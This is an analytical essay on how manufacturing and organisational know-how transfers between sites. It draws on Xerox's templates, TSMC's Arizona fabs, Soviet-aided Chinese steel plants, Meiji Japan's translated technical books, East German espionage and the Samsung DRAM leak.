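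In the 1990s, Xerox wanted its European units to match its success in the United States. According to INSEAD, the designers of one initiative, on computer-assisted sales management, combined several practices in a blueprint, although nobody had ever tested or used those practices together. The European units couldn't make it work, and the company was ready to give up by the time Szulanski arrived. His research suggested that Xerox should first get a working version running in pilot units, which the other units could then use as a benchmark. *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* cites two teaching cases on telephone sales, which came later. The first title includes a question about whether telemarketing was the answer, and the second includes the phrase "the success of telesales".

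Jensen and Szulanski (2007), in *Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, followed the company for eight years, through three successive transfers in 15 countries. They treated the history as a natural experiment in which the repeated treatment was the use of a template. In the usual form of this design, the treatment is present, then removed, then restored. If templates matter, results should get worse without one and recover when it returns, whereas practice alone should make each transfer go better than the last. They looked at whether the units adopted the practices and how they performed, and concluded that templates made transfers more effective.

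The repeated treatment makes this stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But there were only three transfers, and they involved different practices, so some may have been harder than others whether or not there was a template. Observing each transfer in fifteen countries doesn't solve this problem, because they all received the same practices at around the same time.

The failed blueprint also combined practices that had not been shown to work together. A bakery chain might take its kneading from one site, its rising time from a second and its ovens from a third. Each part works where it came from, but the bread may still be terrible, since a rising time that suits one kneading machine may not suit another. Better documentation wouldn't help, because there is no working method to document. Building a pilot establishes a working method and gives people something to inspect,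 so the contrast at Rank Xerox reflects both benefits. A rival with leaked documents about a method already in use would lack a working example to inspect, but the documents would describe a method that works.

Jensen's dissertation, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines* (2006), identifies reference and persuasion as the two main ways that templates and other transfer methods help. The baker with the stopwatch is an example of reference. Persuasion means that people who see a practice working are more likely to believe in it. The importance of each mechanism varies with the stage of the transfer. Persuasion would have been useful in Sialkot, where some cutters told the owners that the new die didn't work. It is probably less important to a company that steals a competitor's methods, since the competitor's products are already on sale.

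### When an exact copy is wrong

Some local differences are too important to ignore. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Western companies that sell shampoo in India, where smaller, cheaper packets suit the market better. A company that insisted on copying its American bottle would lose business there.

Even studies that favour close copying don't support it indefinitely. At Mail Boxes Etc., the advantage of following the plan faded after eight years, and catering to local markets became more important. In a dissertation, Jensen found that moderate adaptation was associated with better performance among units of replicator firms, although any adaptation was harmful early or late in a unit's life. The late effect is hard to interpret, because units near the end may be making changes out of desperation.

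In a completely new setting, there may be nothing suitable to copy. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott, in *Redesigning routines for replication*, argue that a firm then has to redesign its practice before introducing it, since neither exact copying nor gradual evolution is fully appropriate. The redesign they studied failed. One failure doesn't refute their argument, but it does show that the alternatives to copying can still be hard when the template is unsuitable.

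The case for adapting is strongest when the recipient understands why the practice works. Suppose a bakery wants to make ten changes to a process it is copying, any one of which could ruin the bread. If its staff are right 80 percent of the time when they judge a change to be harmless, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If they understand baking well enough to be right 98 percent of the time, the chance is about 82 percent. A bakery with the lower accuracy should copy everything it can, while one with the higher accuracy can reasonably make the changes, especially if it tests them one at a time.

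In *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, Charles Baden-Fuller and Winter make a related distinction between copying from a template and working from principles. Firms can write manuals for either approach, but Baden-Fuller and Winter hold that a manual is rarely if ever enough. In *Principles or templates?*, Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019) examined 237 international consulting projects and found that drawing on principles made projects more responsive to customers, while drawing on templates made them more cost-effective. Both the principles and the templates in this study were written material, so the templates were not working originals, and the study doesn't test whether documents are enough.

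D'Adderio notes that most of the research concerns fairly simple organisations, such as food franchises, which have less reason to innovate. Complicated technology makes the dilemma worse, because it increases both causal ambiguity, which favours exact copying, and the pressure to improve. D'Adderio spent three years studying an electronics company that was transferring production of a computer server and could not postpone either copying or improving. Its staff kept up two patterns of work, one to stay aligned with the original and one to improve on it, and shifted the balance between them over time. Foss cites the furniture company IKEA as another firm that keeps exploring while it replicates, so even its template keeps changing.

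### Descriptions and working parts

A leak can provide some of what a template does, depending on the material. A report or message describes a method, but the recipient can't use it to investigate anything it leaves out. Records of the original's results, such as a fab's measurements, are more useful as a benchmark, but the recipient still can't take new measurements of the original.

Working code can be part of a template, because the recipient can run it. An engineer who wonders whether an odd-looking step matters can delete it, run the code again and compare the results, without asking the person who wrote it. But the full original also includes the source's data, its machines and the people who operate them. If the code needs any of these to run properly, the recipient has to obtain or replace them before making that comparison.

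## TSMC's factories in Arizona

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs, mostly in Taiwan. Since 2021 it has been building copies of its Taiwanese fabs on the northern edge of Phoenix, Arizona. The project can draw on working fabs, detailed documents and staff travelling in both directions, and TSMC owns both the originals and the copies, so it has a strong interest in making the copies work. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, nevertheless called America's attempt to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility" in 2022, according to the technology news site Rest of World.

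### From announcement to volume production

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in May 2020 and started building in April 2021. By December 2022, when TSMC (2022) published a timetable, it had begun a second fab on the site and raised the planned investment to about $40 billion. It later revised both dates:

| | Target in December 2022 | Revised target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
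| First fab (4-nanometre chips) | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since the last quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab (3-nanometre chips) | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Built; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |

The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, and don't mean that every feature on the chip is that size.

TSMC first revised the schedule in July 2023. On the company's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chairman Mark Liu said that the site had too few workers who could install equipment to a chip factory's standards, and moved the start of production to 2025. Trial production began in April 2024. According to TSMC's 2024 annual report, high-volume production began in the last quarter of that year, "earlier than scheduled".

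That was earlier than the revised schedule. The December 2022 timetable gave only the year, and by that measure the first fab was roughly on time. The delay reported in 2023 was a forecast that proved too pessimistic. Work had probably fallen behind TSMC's private plans, though. Hannah Chang's *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (2022) cites a February 2022 press report that the project was already three to six months late.

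The Arizona site made a profit in 2025, its first full year of volume production. The Tribune's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* puts the profit at NT$16.14 billion, or about $514 million. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports operating losses of about $1.25 billion over the previous four years, so the 2025 profit recovered roughly two-fifths of them.

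In January 2026, TSMC brought its second fab forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Equipment, the cause of the trouble in 2023, was due to start arriving at that fab in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). On 4 December, TSMC began building a fifth fab. The total planned investment is $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

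These dates are a poor measure of how hard the process was to copy, because they also depend on demand for the chips. Strong demand led TSMC to bring the second fab forward, and weak demand may have helped delay the first. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) noted that the chip market was sluggish at the time of the delay and that TSMC expected its sales to fall by 10 percent that year.

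### Where the difficulties arose

Before a fab can process wafers, builders have to connect its machines to supplies of gas, chemicals, water and power. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* explains that the placement of pipes and equipment affects the factory's efficiency and quality, so the work needs experienced people. TSMC brought in contractors it had used for years in Taiwan. One of them, United Integrated Services, had never operated in the United States. Its president told Nikkei Asia that the firm had underestimated its costs, the wait for permits and how detailed blueprints needed to be in a new location.

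American construction unions distrusted TSMC's account of the labour shortage. They complained of safety hazards and asked whether TSMC wanted an excuse to import cheaper workers, according to Rest of World. The two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring in December 2023.

Permits were slow partly because no chip factory of this kind had been built in Phoenix before. Intel's Arizona fabs are under another city's jurisdiction. TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists to help local officials draft regulations, and chief executive C.C. Wei said the work produced about 18,000 rules. A project manager at United Integrated Services expected an inspection of electrical work in one small area to take a day, but it took three months. In *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) estimate that permits take about twice as long in the United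 States as in Taiwan, which sets deadlines for some approvals.

Some problems remained after the first fab was built. In May 2026, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council, Yeh Chun-hsien, visited the site and reported that TSMC was still worried about water in the desert, a stable power supply, visas for foreign staff and a shortage of labour.

Suppliers have been another problem. TSMC says it can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan. Most of its raw-material suppliers had not opened plants in Arizona by late 2025, and several chemical companies had temporarily paused their American investments because of rising costs and labour shortages. Even willing suppliers take time to move, because chemicals from a new plant can need up to 12 months of extra testing before chipmakers will use them.

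The most expensive production failure on record at TSMC's Arizona site came from a supplier. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it buys gas from the industrial company Linde. In the third quarter of 2025, an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab, ruining thousands of wafers, according to Chen's *TSMC reportedly set to build 12 Arizona fabs*. The site's quarterly profit fell from NT$4.232 billion to NT$41 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025), and industry sources blamed the gas for most of the fall. An in-house system could also have failed, but this failure began in a part of the operation that differed from TSMC's setup in Taiwan.

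Americans at the fab complained of rigid hierarchies and long hours, while Taiwanese engineers thought the Americans lacked dedication, according to Rest of World's interviews with more than 20 current and former employees. All spoke anonymously, and some had left unhappy. But *What Works in Taiwan Doesn't Always Work in Arizona*, a New York Times article reposted by Nenni, reports that the site's director of employee relations also acknowledged that doing well in Taiwan did not mean the company could bring its Taiwanese practice to Arizona. TSMC held fewer and smaller meetings and trained managers in communication.

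All this made the fab expensive. Mark Liu told investors that overseas fabs cost more at first because they operate at a smaller scale, costs are higher throughout the supply chain, and the local industry is immature. These three reasons would apply even if the staff copied the process perfectly.

The public record contains much less about the chip recipe itself. Recruits described trouble learning it, but there are no reports that it failed to work in Arizona after TSMC installed it. The engineers who had trained to run the fab were ready before it was, which also suggests that the building was the bottleneck. After the delay, TSMC gave some of them remote work for the original fab in Taiwan and sent others to oversee construction crews.

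Most of the known difficulties therefore lay outside the recipe, but they could still involve know-how. Fitting out a fab is also a skilled practice, and it proved hard to transfer. The contractors had done it many times in Taiwan but still struggled with unfamiliar rules, inspectors and crews. The president of United Integrated Services warned others against trying to copy exactly what had worked elsewhere. TSMC's process engineers had the opposite instruction, to reproduce an existing fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, much as Intel's engineers do under Copy Exactly. Both may have been right, since silicon behaves the same way in both countries, while construction depends on local conditions.

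TSMC also has more reason to talk about permits than about faults in its process, because news of faults would alarm customers. Its silence about faults is therefore weak evidence that there were none, so we should also look at what the fab produced.

### The four-point yield claim

In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's American division, told a webinar that the yield in Arizona was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) cites a webinar participant for this remark. A TSMC spokesperson declined to comment directly on the remark.

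Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution. One is that the 4-nanometre process had already been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so TSMC had optimised its settings before sending them to Arizona. This barely weakens the result as an example of copying, because a transfer is meant to spare the recipient the source's early mistakes. But it limits what the case can show, because by 2024 TSMC understood the process about as well as a chipmaker ever understands one, and a newer process would have been harder to copy.

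The other reason is that Arizona started with chips that are easier to make. Most of its early output was processors for Apple and AMD of about 100 square millimetres, while the Tainan fab was also making Nvidia chips of nearly 800. A larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. Suppose flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square millimetres, and a single flaw ruins a chip. The expected yield is then

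yield = e^(−A/1,000)

where *A* is the chip's area in square millimetres. For a chip of 100 square millimetres, the yield is 90.5 percent. For one of 800, it is only 45 percent, even though the fab is equally clean.

Cassidy did say that the Taiwanese fabs were comparable. If TSMC had compared Arizona's small chips with Tainan's largest ones, the gap would probably have been much wider than 4 points, so the comparison may have allowed for size to some extent. But a modest remaining difference in size would be enough to explain the whole gap. At the same rate of flaws, a 145-square-millimetre chip has a yield of 86.5 percent, 4 points below that of a 100-square-millimetre chip.

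It is safer to conclude that Arizona's yields roughly matched Taiwan's. TSMC called them "comparable" in its annual report, as did Wei in January 2025, in remarks published by the Arizona Technology Council. The City of Phoenix used the same word in 2026. These statements presumably all go back to TSMC, which has not published the figures. Five former American employees also told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes cherry-picked or falsified data to please managers or customers. Those allegations are a reason to want outside confirmation of Cassidy's figure, but they are not evidence that it is wrong, since they were anonymous and came before his claim.

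The fab's orders provide some indirect evidence about its yields. Apple says TSMC is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in Arizona in 2026. Nikkei Asia reports that the fab also makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors, so it no longer depends on small chips. Customers don't reveal yields either, but a fab with serious quality problems would find it hard to keep such orders and still make a profit. Yeh says TSMC told him it was surprised by how smoothly the first fab's trial run went, which suggests the company had expected more trouble.

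### WaferTech and Kumamoto

TSMC had tried to reproduce its Taiwanese operations in America before. In 1996 it decided to set up WaferTech, a fab in Camas, Washington, with three of its customers. Morris Chang expected costs to be close to Taiwan's, which he later called extremely naive. Nearly every cost exceeded the estimates, and WaferTech's managers had trouble coordinating with head office. TSMC eventually assigned its senior vice president of operations to fix the plant's problems. Patel and colleagues report that operations took four years to return to normal, and that profit margins remained 20 to 25 percent lower than on identical products made in Taiwan.

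The word "identical" indicates that WaferTech could make the same chips as the Taiwanese fabs, just less profitably. In 2022, Morris Chang said the plant had run into problems with costs, people and culture, but he did not mention the manufacturing process. Poor yields could still have contributed to the costs, since no published figures rule that out.

Arizona did better financially than WaferTech, making a profit in its first full year. TSMC had 25 more years of experience by then, and Morris Chang thought it was far better prepared. It also had more outside help, including $6.6 billion in direct funding from the US government, according to NIST, which runs the programme, plus loans and tax credits. Demand for AI chips was strong enough for TSMC to plan price rises to cover its overseas costs. Subsidies and good timing therefore explain part of the improvement since WaferTech, and it isn't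 possible to say how much came from TSMC getting better at moving its know-how.

A fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a more useful comparison because TSMC built it at nearly the same time. Construction started about a year later than in Arizona, but the fab caught up. It opened in February 2024 and began volume production at the end of that year, with what TSMC calls a very good yield. Rest of World credits generous government support, local partners and construction crews that worked around the clock.

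TSMC's success in Kumamoto is consistent with the idea that conditions in Phoenix, rather than a general weakness at moving its processes abroad, caused most of the delay there. But the Kumamoto factory makes much older chips, of the 12- to 28-nanometre generations, which TSMC had been making for years and which need less advanced equipment. Some of the difference in speed may come from the technology rather than the country.

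TSMC has also had delays in Japan. In June 2025, Wei said that TSMC would hold off building a second Kumamoto fab until the traffic improved, because a drive that once took 10 to 15 minutes now took almost an hour. Wu (2025), in *TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump*, adds that the company's American plans had made the Japanese fab less urgent. Construction had begun by October, according to TrendForce (2025). Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan as well as Arizona, so it may eventually be possible to compare fabs in the two countries that use the same process.

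### People sent in both directions

Hannah Chang describes a team of TSMC engineers who worked day after day to write procedures for production and equipment maintenance, chart the Taiwanese fab's production flow in exhaustive detail, and translate it all into English. One employee compared the project to baking bread with the same oven, flour, temperature, moulds and written procedures in both places.

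TSMC used in-person training as well as documents to transfer its know-how to Arizona. From April 2021, it flew newly hired Americans to Tainan to learn at the fab that Arizona would copy. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) reports that 600 people took part and that the programme lasted 12 to 18 months. At an average of 15 months each, their training would total 750 person-years, though dozens left before finishing.

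The training had obvious flaws. Most of the recruits spoke no Chinese, and many had come straight from university. Errors in the English versions of TSMC's systems made their tasks harder to learn. Each recruit was supposed to have a Taiwanese partner, but some partners were too busy to help, and others had just moved from different production lines and didn't know the work well. One manager told a trainee to follow the daily handover meetings, which were in Mandarin, by looking at the slides.

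TSMC's precautions against leaks made this worse. Staff could not use personal devices in the fab or upload work documents to Google's translation service. One engineer resorted to copying Chinese text into a handwriting-recognition program, which didn't work very well. Rules meant to protect documents from competitors can evidently also prevent a company's own recruits from understanding them.

Several recruits said they mostly watched other people work and rarely handled problems themselves. One, whom Rest of World calls Bruce, compared it to watching a teacher solve 500 problems on a blackboard and then failing the test. The trainees who spoke to AmCham Taiwan were more positive, and reported friendly supervisors and workweeks of 40 to 45 hours. But they still worked for TSMC at the time, and they also complained about the translations.

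In Szulanski's terms, these recruits had limited absorptive capacity and an arduous relationship with the source, two of the three barriers with the largest weights in his 1996 survey. The first fab nevertheless matched Taiwan's yields, probably in part because TSMC also brought in employees from Taiwan. In 2022 it was preparing to send around 300. By 2024, about half of the site's 2,200 staff had come from Taiwan, and TrendForce puts the number of Taiwanese engineers on three-year postings at more than 1,000. Most of them had presumably used TSMC's methods before they arrived, though not necessarily the 4-nanometre process. One American engineer complained that managers gave the important tasks to the Taiwanese staff.

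Arizona's yields are good evidence that TSMC's process can work there. They are weaker evidence that American engineers could run it by themselves, because the engineers TSMC sent from Taiwan may be doing the difficult parts.

The Arizona factories also don't show what TSMC could have achieved with the manuals alone, because TSMC, like Intel, combined documents with training, experienced staff and continuing contact with the original fab. Measuring what each contributed would require comparing factories that received each kind of help with factories that didn't.

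TSMC had good reason to send many people even if it thought the documents would probably be enough, so the number it sent is weak evidence that they were needed. If each posting cost $300,000 a year, a thousand engineers for three years would cost $900 million, a little over 2 percent of the $40 billion that TSMC had planned to spend on two fabs. That would be a reasonable price for insurance against a long period of poor yields.

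A better test of what the local staff have learned may be coming, because many of the three-year postings are nearing their end. TSMC may try to extend some of them, but it has said it can't keep relying on people from Taiwan. It has been training more technicians in Arizona through apprenticeships of 18 to 24 months, and Taipei Times (2024) reported plans for 130 full-time apprentices by 2025. If yields hold up as the Taiwanese engineers leave, that would suggest the local staff have acquired the know-how.

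Sohail reports in *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* that Arizona engineers are again travelling to Taiwan, this time to learn the newer 3- and 2-nanometre processes. Their site already makes advanced chips in high volume, so they should get far more out of a manual than the graduates who arrived in 2021. TSMC still wants them to learn in Taiwan.

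## What documents achieve without their authors' help

Intel and TSMC both sent people along with their documents. By contrast, some factories in China received Soviet machines and blueprints without the experts who were meant to come with them. The Soviet Union had been helping China build copies of Soviet factories, but the two governments fell out, and in 1960 the Soviet experts went home before training everyone they were supposed to.

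### Steel plants that lost their teachers

Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed 304 Chinese steel plants for about 40 years. The plants belonged to the "156 Projects", a programme of heavy industry worth almost half of China's 1949 GDP. Each plant was meant to duplicate a particular Soviet one. The Soviet Union promised modern machinery, blueprints, and experts who would stay for about three years. The experts were to teach engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, show supervisors how to plan work and control quality, and train technicians on the new machines.

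Almost everything arrived late because fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the Soviet side and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. By July 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, 98 plants had received both equipment and training and 91 had received only the equipment. The other 115 had received neither and kept using older Chinese machinery.

Luck played a large part in this. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were supposed to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts trained the workers in Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s and found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At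 Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

For the first two years, plants that received only the equipment made about as much steel as plants that received nothing, probably because nobody had shown the staff how to run the machines. By the seventh year they made 12 percent more, but this advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically detectable after 20 years. Plants that also received the training made 7.9 percent more steel than the equipment-only plants within two years, 19.1 percent more within 20 years and 48.7 percent more after 40. They used similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron.

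Surprisingly, the gap kept growing even though the Soviet furnaces that the experts had taught people to operate were out of date by the late 1960s. The trained plants were more likely to adopt the newer processes that replaced those furnaces, and they opened their own technical schools, which passed the skills on. Much of what the experts transferred was therefore absorptive capacity, the ability to learn new technologies.

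This is much better evidence than a survey of managers' memories. The three groups of plants had similar output, staff and trends before the transfers, and the delays had little to do with how promising each plant was. Managers had reasons to exaggerate output in the internal reports that supplied the figures, because they worked under central planning. But customers could check the deliveries, and exaggeration would distort the comparison only if the trained plants exaggerated more. Giorcelli and Li also found a similar pattern across all the industries in the programme. In 1985, value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the inputs it bought) was 41.5 percent higher at firms that received training than at firms that received only equipment.

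The study still doesn't isolate the value of documents. No group received blueprints without machines, so the equipment-only plants' early gain may have come entirely from better furnaces. The experts also brought their own documents, since part of their job was to share technical data and product designs, and they took their materials when they left. The 91 plants without training therefore lacked some of the documents as well as the teachers.

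Some of the experts' lessons would have fitted on a page or two. One was a method of taking regular samples that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so staff could correct a batch while making it instead of having to scrap it at the end. A clear written procedure might have taught an experienced steelmaker the same thing, but few of these plants had many experienced steelmakers. In 1957, fewer than 35 percent of the engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had an education beyond technical middle school. Recipients with more experienced and better-educated staff would probably have lost less when the experts left.

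### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan provides more encouraging evidence about written knowledge. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that the country's rapid industrialisation during the Meiji period (1868 to 1912) depended on codification. Codification means writing technical knowledge down so that readers can use it without meeting the person it came from.

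A search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that 84 percent of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese. Japanese also had no words for many of the things the books described, so translators had to create them. In 1866, the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi coined *denshin* for "telegraph" from the characters for "electric" and "message". Government dictionaries published in 1862 and 1871 helped translators settle on the same terms.

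After that, the number of Western technical books translated into Japanese rose quickly, from eight between 1500 and 1860 to a total of 608 by 1900. Most of the translators whose careers are known worked for the government. By 1890, counting original works, Japanese had more technical books than any other language except English and French. Manufactured goods' share of Japan's exports rose at about the same time, from around a quarter until 1883 to about 60 percent by 1896.

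So much else was changing in Japan that the timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries. If the books mattered, exports should have grown fastest in the industries that had the most to learn from British inventions, and only after the books appeared.

To estimate how much each industry had to learn, they compared the words in its English-language manuals with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure is *cosine similarity*:

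similarity = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

*P* is a list of how often each word appears in the patents, and *M* is the same list for an industry's manuals. P · M is the sum of the products of each word's two numbers, and |P| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *P*. The formula gives 1 if the two texts use words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "spindle", "engine" and "kiln". These appear 3, 4 and 0 times in the patents, 4, 3 and 0 times in a manual on yarn, and 0, 3 and 4 times in a manual on charcoal. The yarn manual scores (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and the charcoal manual scores (0 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5), or 0.48. The researchers' scores were much lower because real texts have thousands of words and they gave less weight to words that appear everywhere. Textile yarn had the highest score,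 at 0.146, and charcoal was near the bottom, at 0.007.

Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in a Japanese industry one standard deviation higher on this measure, and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The export estimate covers only 71 industries and is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 19 points. The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, when Japan still had few technical books, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn, but this relationship had clearly reversed by 1895. Other Asian and low-income regions, which had few technical books in their own languages, showed no such reversal.

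Japan relied on people as well as books. Its government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of training, and it paid for Japanese students and officials to go abroad. One government purchasing agent said it was important to bring home a "live machine", meaning an instructor, as well as a "dead" one. But there were far too few of these people to teach every entrepreneur who could buy a book.

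Juhász and colleagues point out that the hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875, well before exports took off, which suggests that the foreigners were not enough by themselves. But they could still have had a delayed effect, since their main contribution was training engineers. The Imperial College of Engineering opened in 1871 with a Scottish head and lessons in English, and its early graduates would have been gaining experience in industry just as the technical books multiplied. These graduates would also have been most useful in the industries with the most British technology. Comparing industries therefore cannot fully separate the engineers' contribution from that of the books.

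Many readers also had a machine in front of them. Large cotton mills trained their workers from translated catalogues and instructions published by Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machinery. A worker who didn't understand a page could look at the machine. By 1910, Japanese textile mills were within 4 percent of British mills in output per unit of capital.

Reading without such help could be slow. In the 1850s, a Japanese lord showed an adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book about cotton spinning. Ishikawa could not read English, so he had it translated into Dutch, which took a year. The book persuaded the lord to plan a mill, but the mill did not open until 1867, 11 years after he hired Ishikawa.

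China later tried something similar with much less success. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, while incomes barely grew. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's economic policies and conclude that codification is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of development. The 91 steel plants without Soviet training were operating in those same years, and their advantage faded even as general technical books became much more common.

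The Japanese evidence still supports the claim that people on the other side of the world could learn much of the know-how of the Industrial Revolution from print, provided they were literate and had some technical education. The manuals were unusually helpful, though, because their authors wrote them for strangers. One American guide to cotton spinning from 1851 covered everything from the dimensions of the building to the maintenance of each machine. A company's internal papers are more up to date than a published manual, but their authors can assume that readers already know the building and the machines.

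### East Germany's stolen information

Industrial espionage is closer to a leak, because the owners of the information don't want the recipient to have it. East Germany stole Western technology on a large scale, and its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what came in. By luck, the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of information received from informants between 1970 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each.

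Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what the information was worth. They matched the keywords to sectors of the economy, then tested whether sectors that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in *total factor productivity*, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

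The study found that the stolen information significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An East German sector that was half as productive as its Western counterpart, for example, would have been only about 43 percent as productive.

A simple correlation could be misleading here because the Stasi may have sent its best informants after the technology of sectors that were already about to improve. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version of the study, addressed this by using cases in which informants suddenly stopped reporting. The loss of an informant in Munich should have little to do with the prospects of a factory in Dresden, except through the missing information. This method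 gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The stolen information also did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, where it should have had no effect.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 2017 version put the average productivity gap between West and East at 189 percent in 1989, and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That is less than half the effect in the published version, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the analysis is done. Sectors also differed widely. In electronics, the 2017 version estimated that the gap would have been 562 percent without espionage, instead of 416 percent.

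Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so the number of stolen files is a poor guide to the damage. The benefits were also particularly large in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. The most backward sectors had the most to learn, but they probably also had the least absorptive capacity.

People mostly did not move with this information. The typical informant was an engineer or another mid-ranking employee who kept a job in the West and passed material to the Stasi. East German engineers could not visit the Western factory or work beside the people who wrote the documents, so this case is the best evidence here that written technical information can help a recipient without their cooperation.

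The Stasi's espionage differs from a single leak because the informants were insiders who understood the technology, so they could choose what was worth sending and send more when something was missing. The Stasi also had a department for acquiring goods that the West refused to sell to communist countries, so some factories may have received machines as well as information about them. Glitz and Meyersson report that their results held when they allowed for other channels of technology transfer, but their indicators may have missed some of what crossed the border.

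Espionage also had a drawback for East Germany, because sectors that received more stolen information tended to do less research of their own. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure, partly for this reason and partly because the secrecy around stolen technology clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage displaced research but call the programme a success. The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. East Germany did better than it would have without the stolen information, but it remained far behind the country it was copying.

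### Samsung's memory-chip process

A recent case from the chip industry involves both documents and hired staff. The South Korean company Samsung makes DRAM, the memory computers use for data they are currently working on. 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, says Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) developing its 18-nanometre DRAM process. In 2016, the process leaked to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company that later mass-produced DRAM.

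The written material was extensive. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, a Tom's Hardware article on a later ruling, describes a recipe of 620 steps and a plan known as "Project Hefei". Such a recipe contains much of what Intel's engineers would enter into their machines during a transfer. It would spare the recipient many experiments, even if they had to adjust some steps.

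South Korean courts have convicted several people over the leak:

- **Kim**, a former Samsung manager, received seven years in prison at the first trial, according to Digitimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeals court reduced this to six years in July 2025. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, because the lower courts had treated some separate offences as one. In April 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won, as the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports.
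- **Jeon**, a former Samsung researcher, received seven years from the Seoul Central District Court the same week. According to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026), Jeon was one of ten people indicted in 2025.
- **Two people connected with a partner company** received short sentences at Kim's retrial, one of them suspended, after the court overturned parts of their earlier acquittals.

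These people brought CXMT experience as well as files. According to Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison for Leaking Samsung Electronics’*, prosecutors charged Jeon with leaking the process, in collusion with Kim, while moving to CXMT. Jeon had spent almost three decades at Samsung. An engineer with that much experience could tell CXMT which steps were delicate and recognise a fault that the recipe didn't mention. In effect, CXMT had some of the help that TSMC gave Arizona by posting engineers there, but without Samsung's agreement.

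CXMT got the documents through the people it recruited, so it had a reason to hire them even if it could have followed the recipe alone. The hiring therefore doesn't prove that the recipe would have been useless without them. But the recruits' experience may equally have mattered more than anything they had written down. The case has no comparison like the one between trained and untrained steel plants, so it can't show whether CXMT needed that experience.

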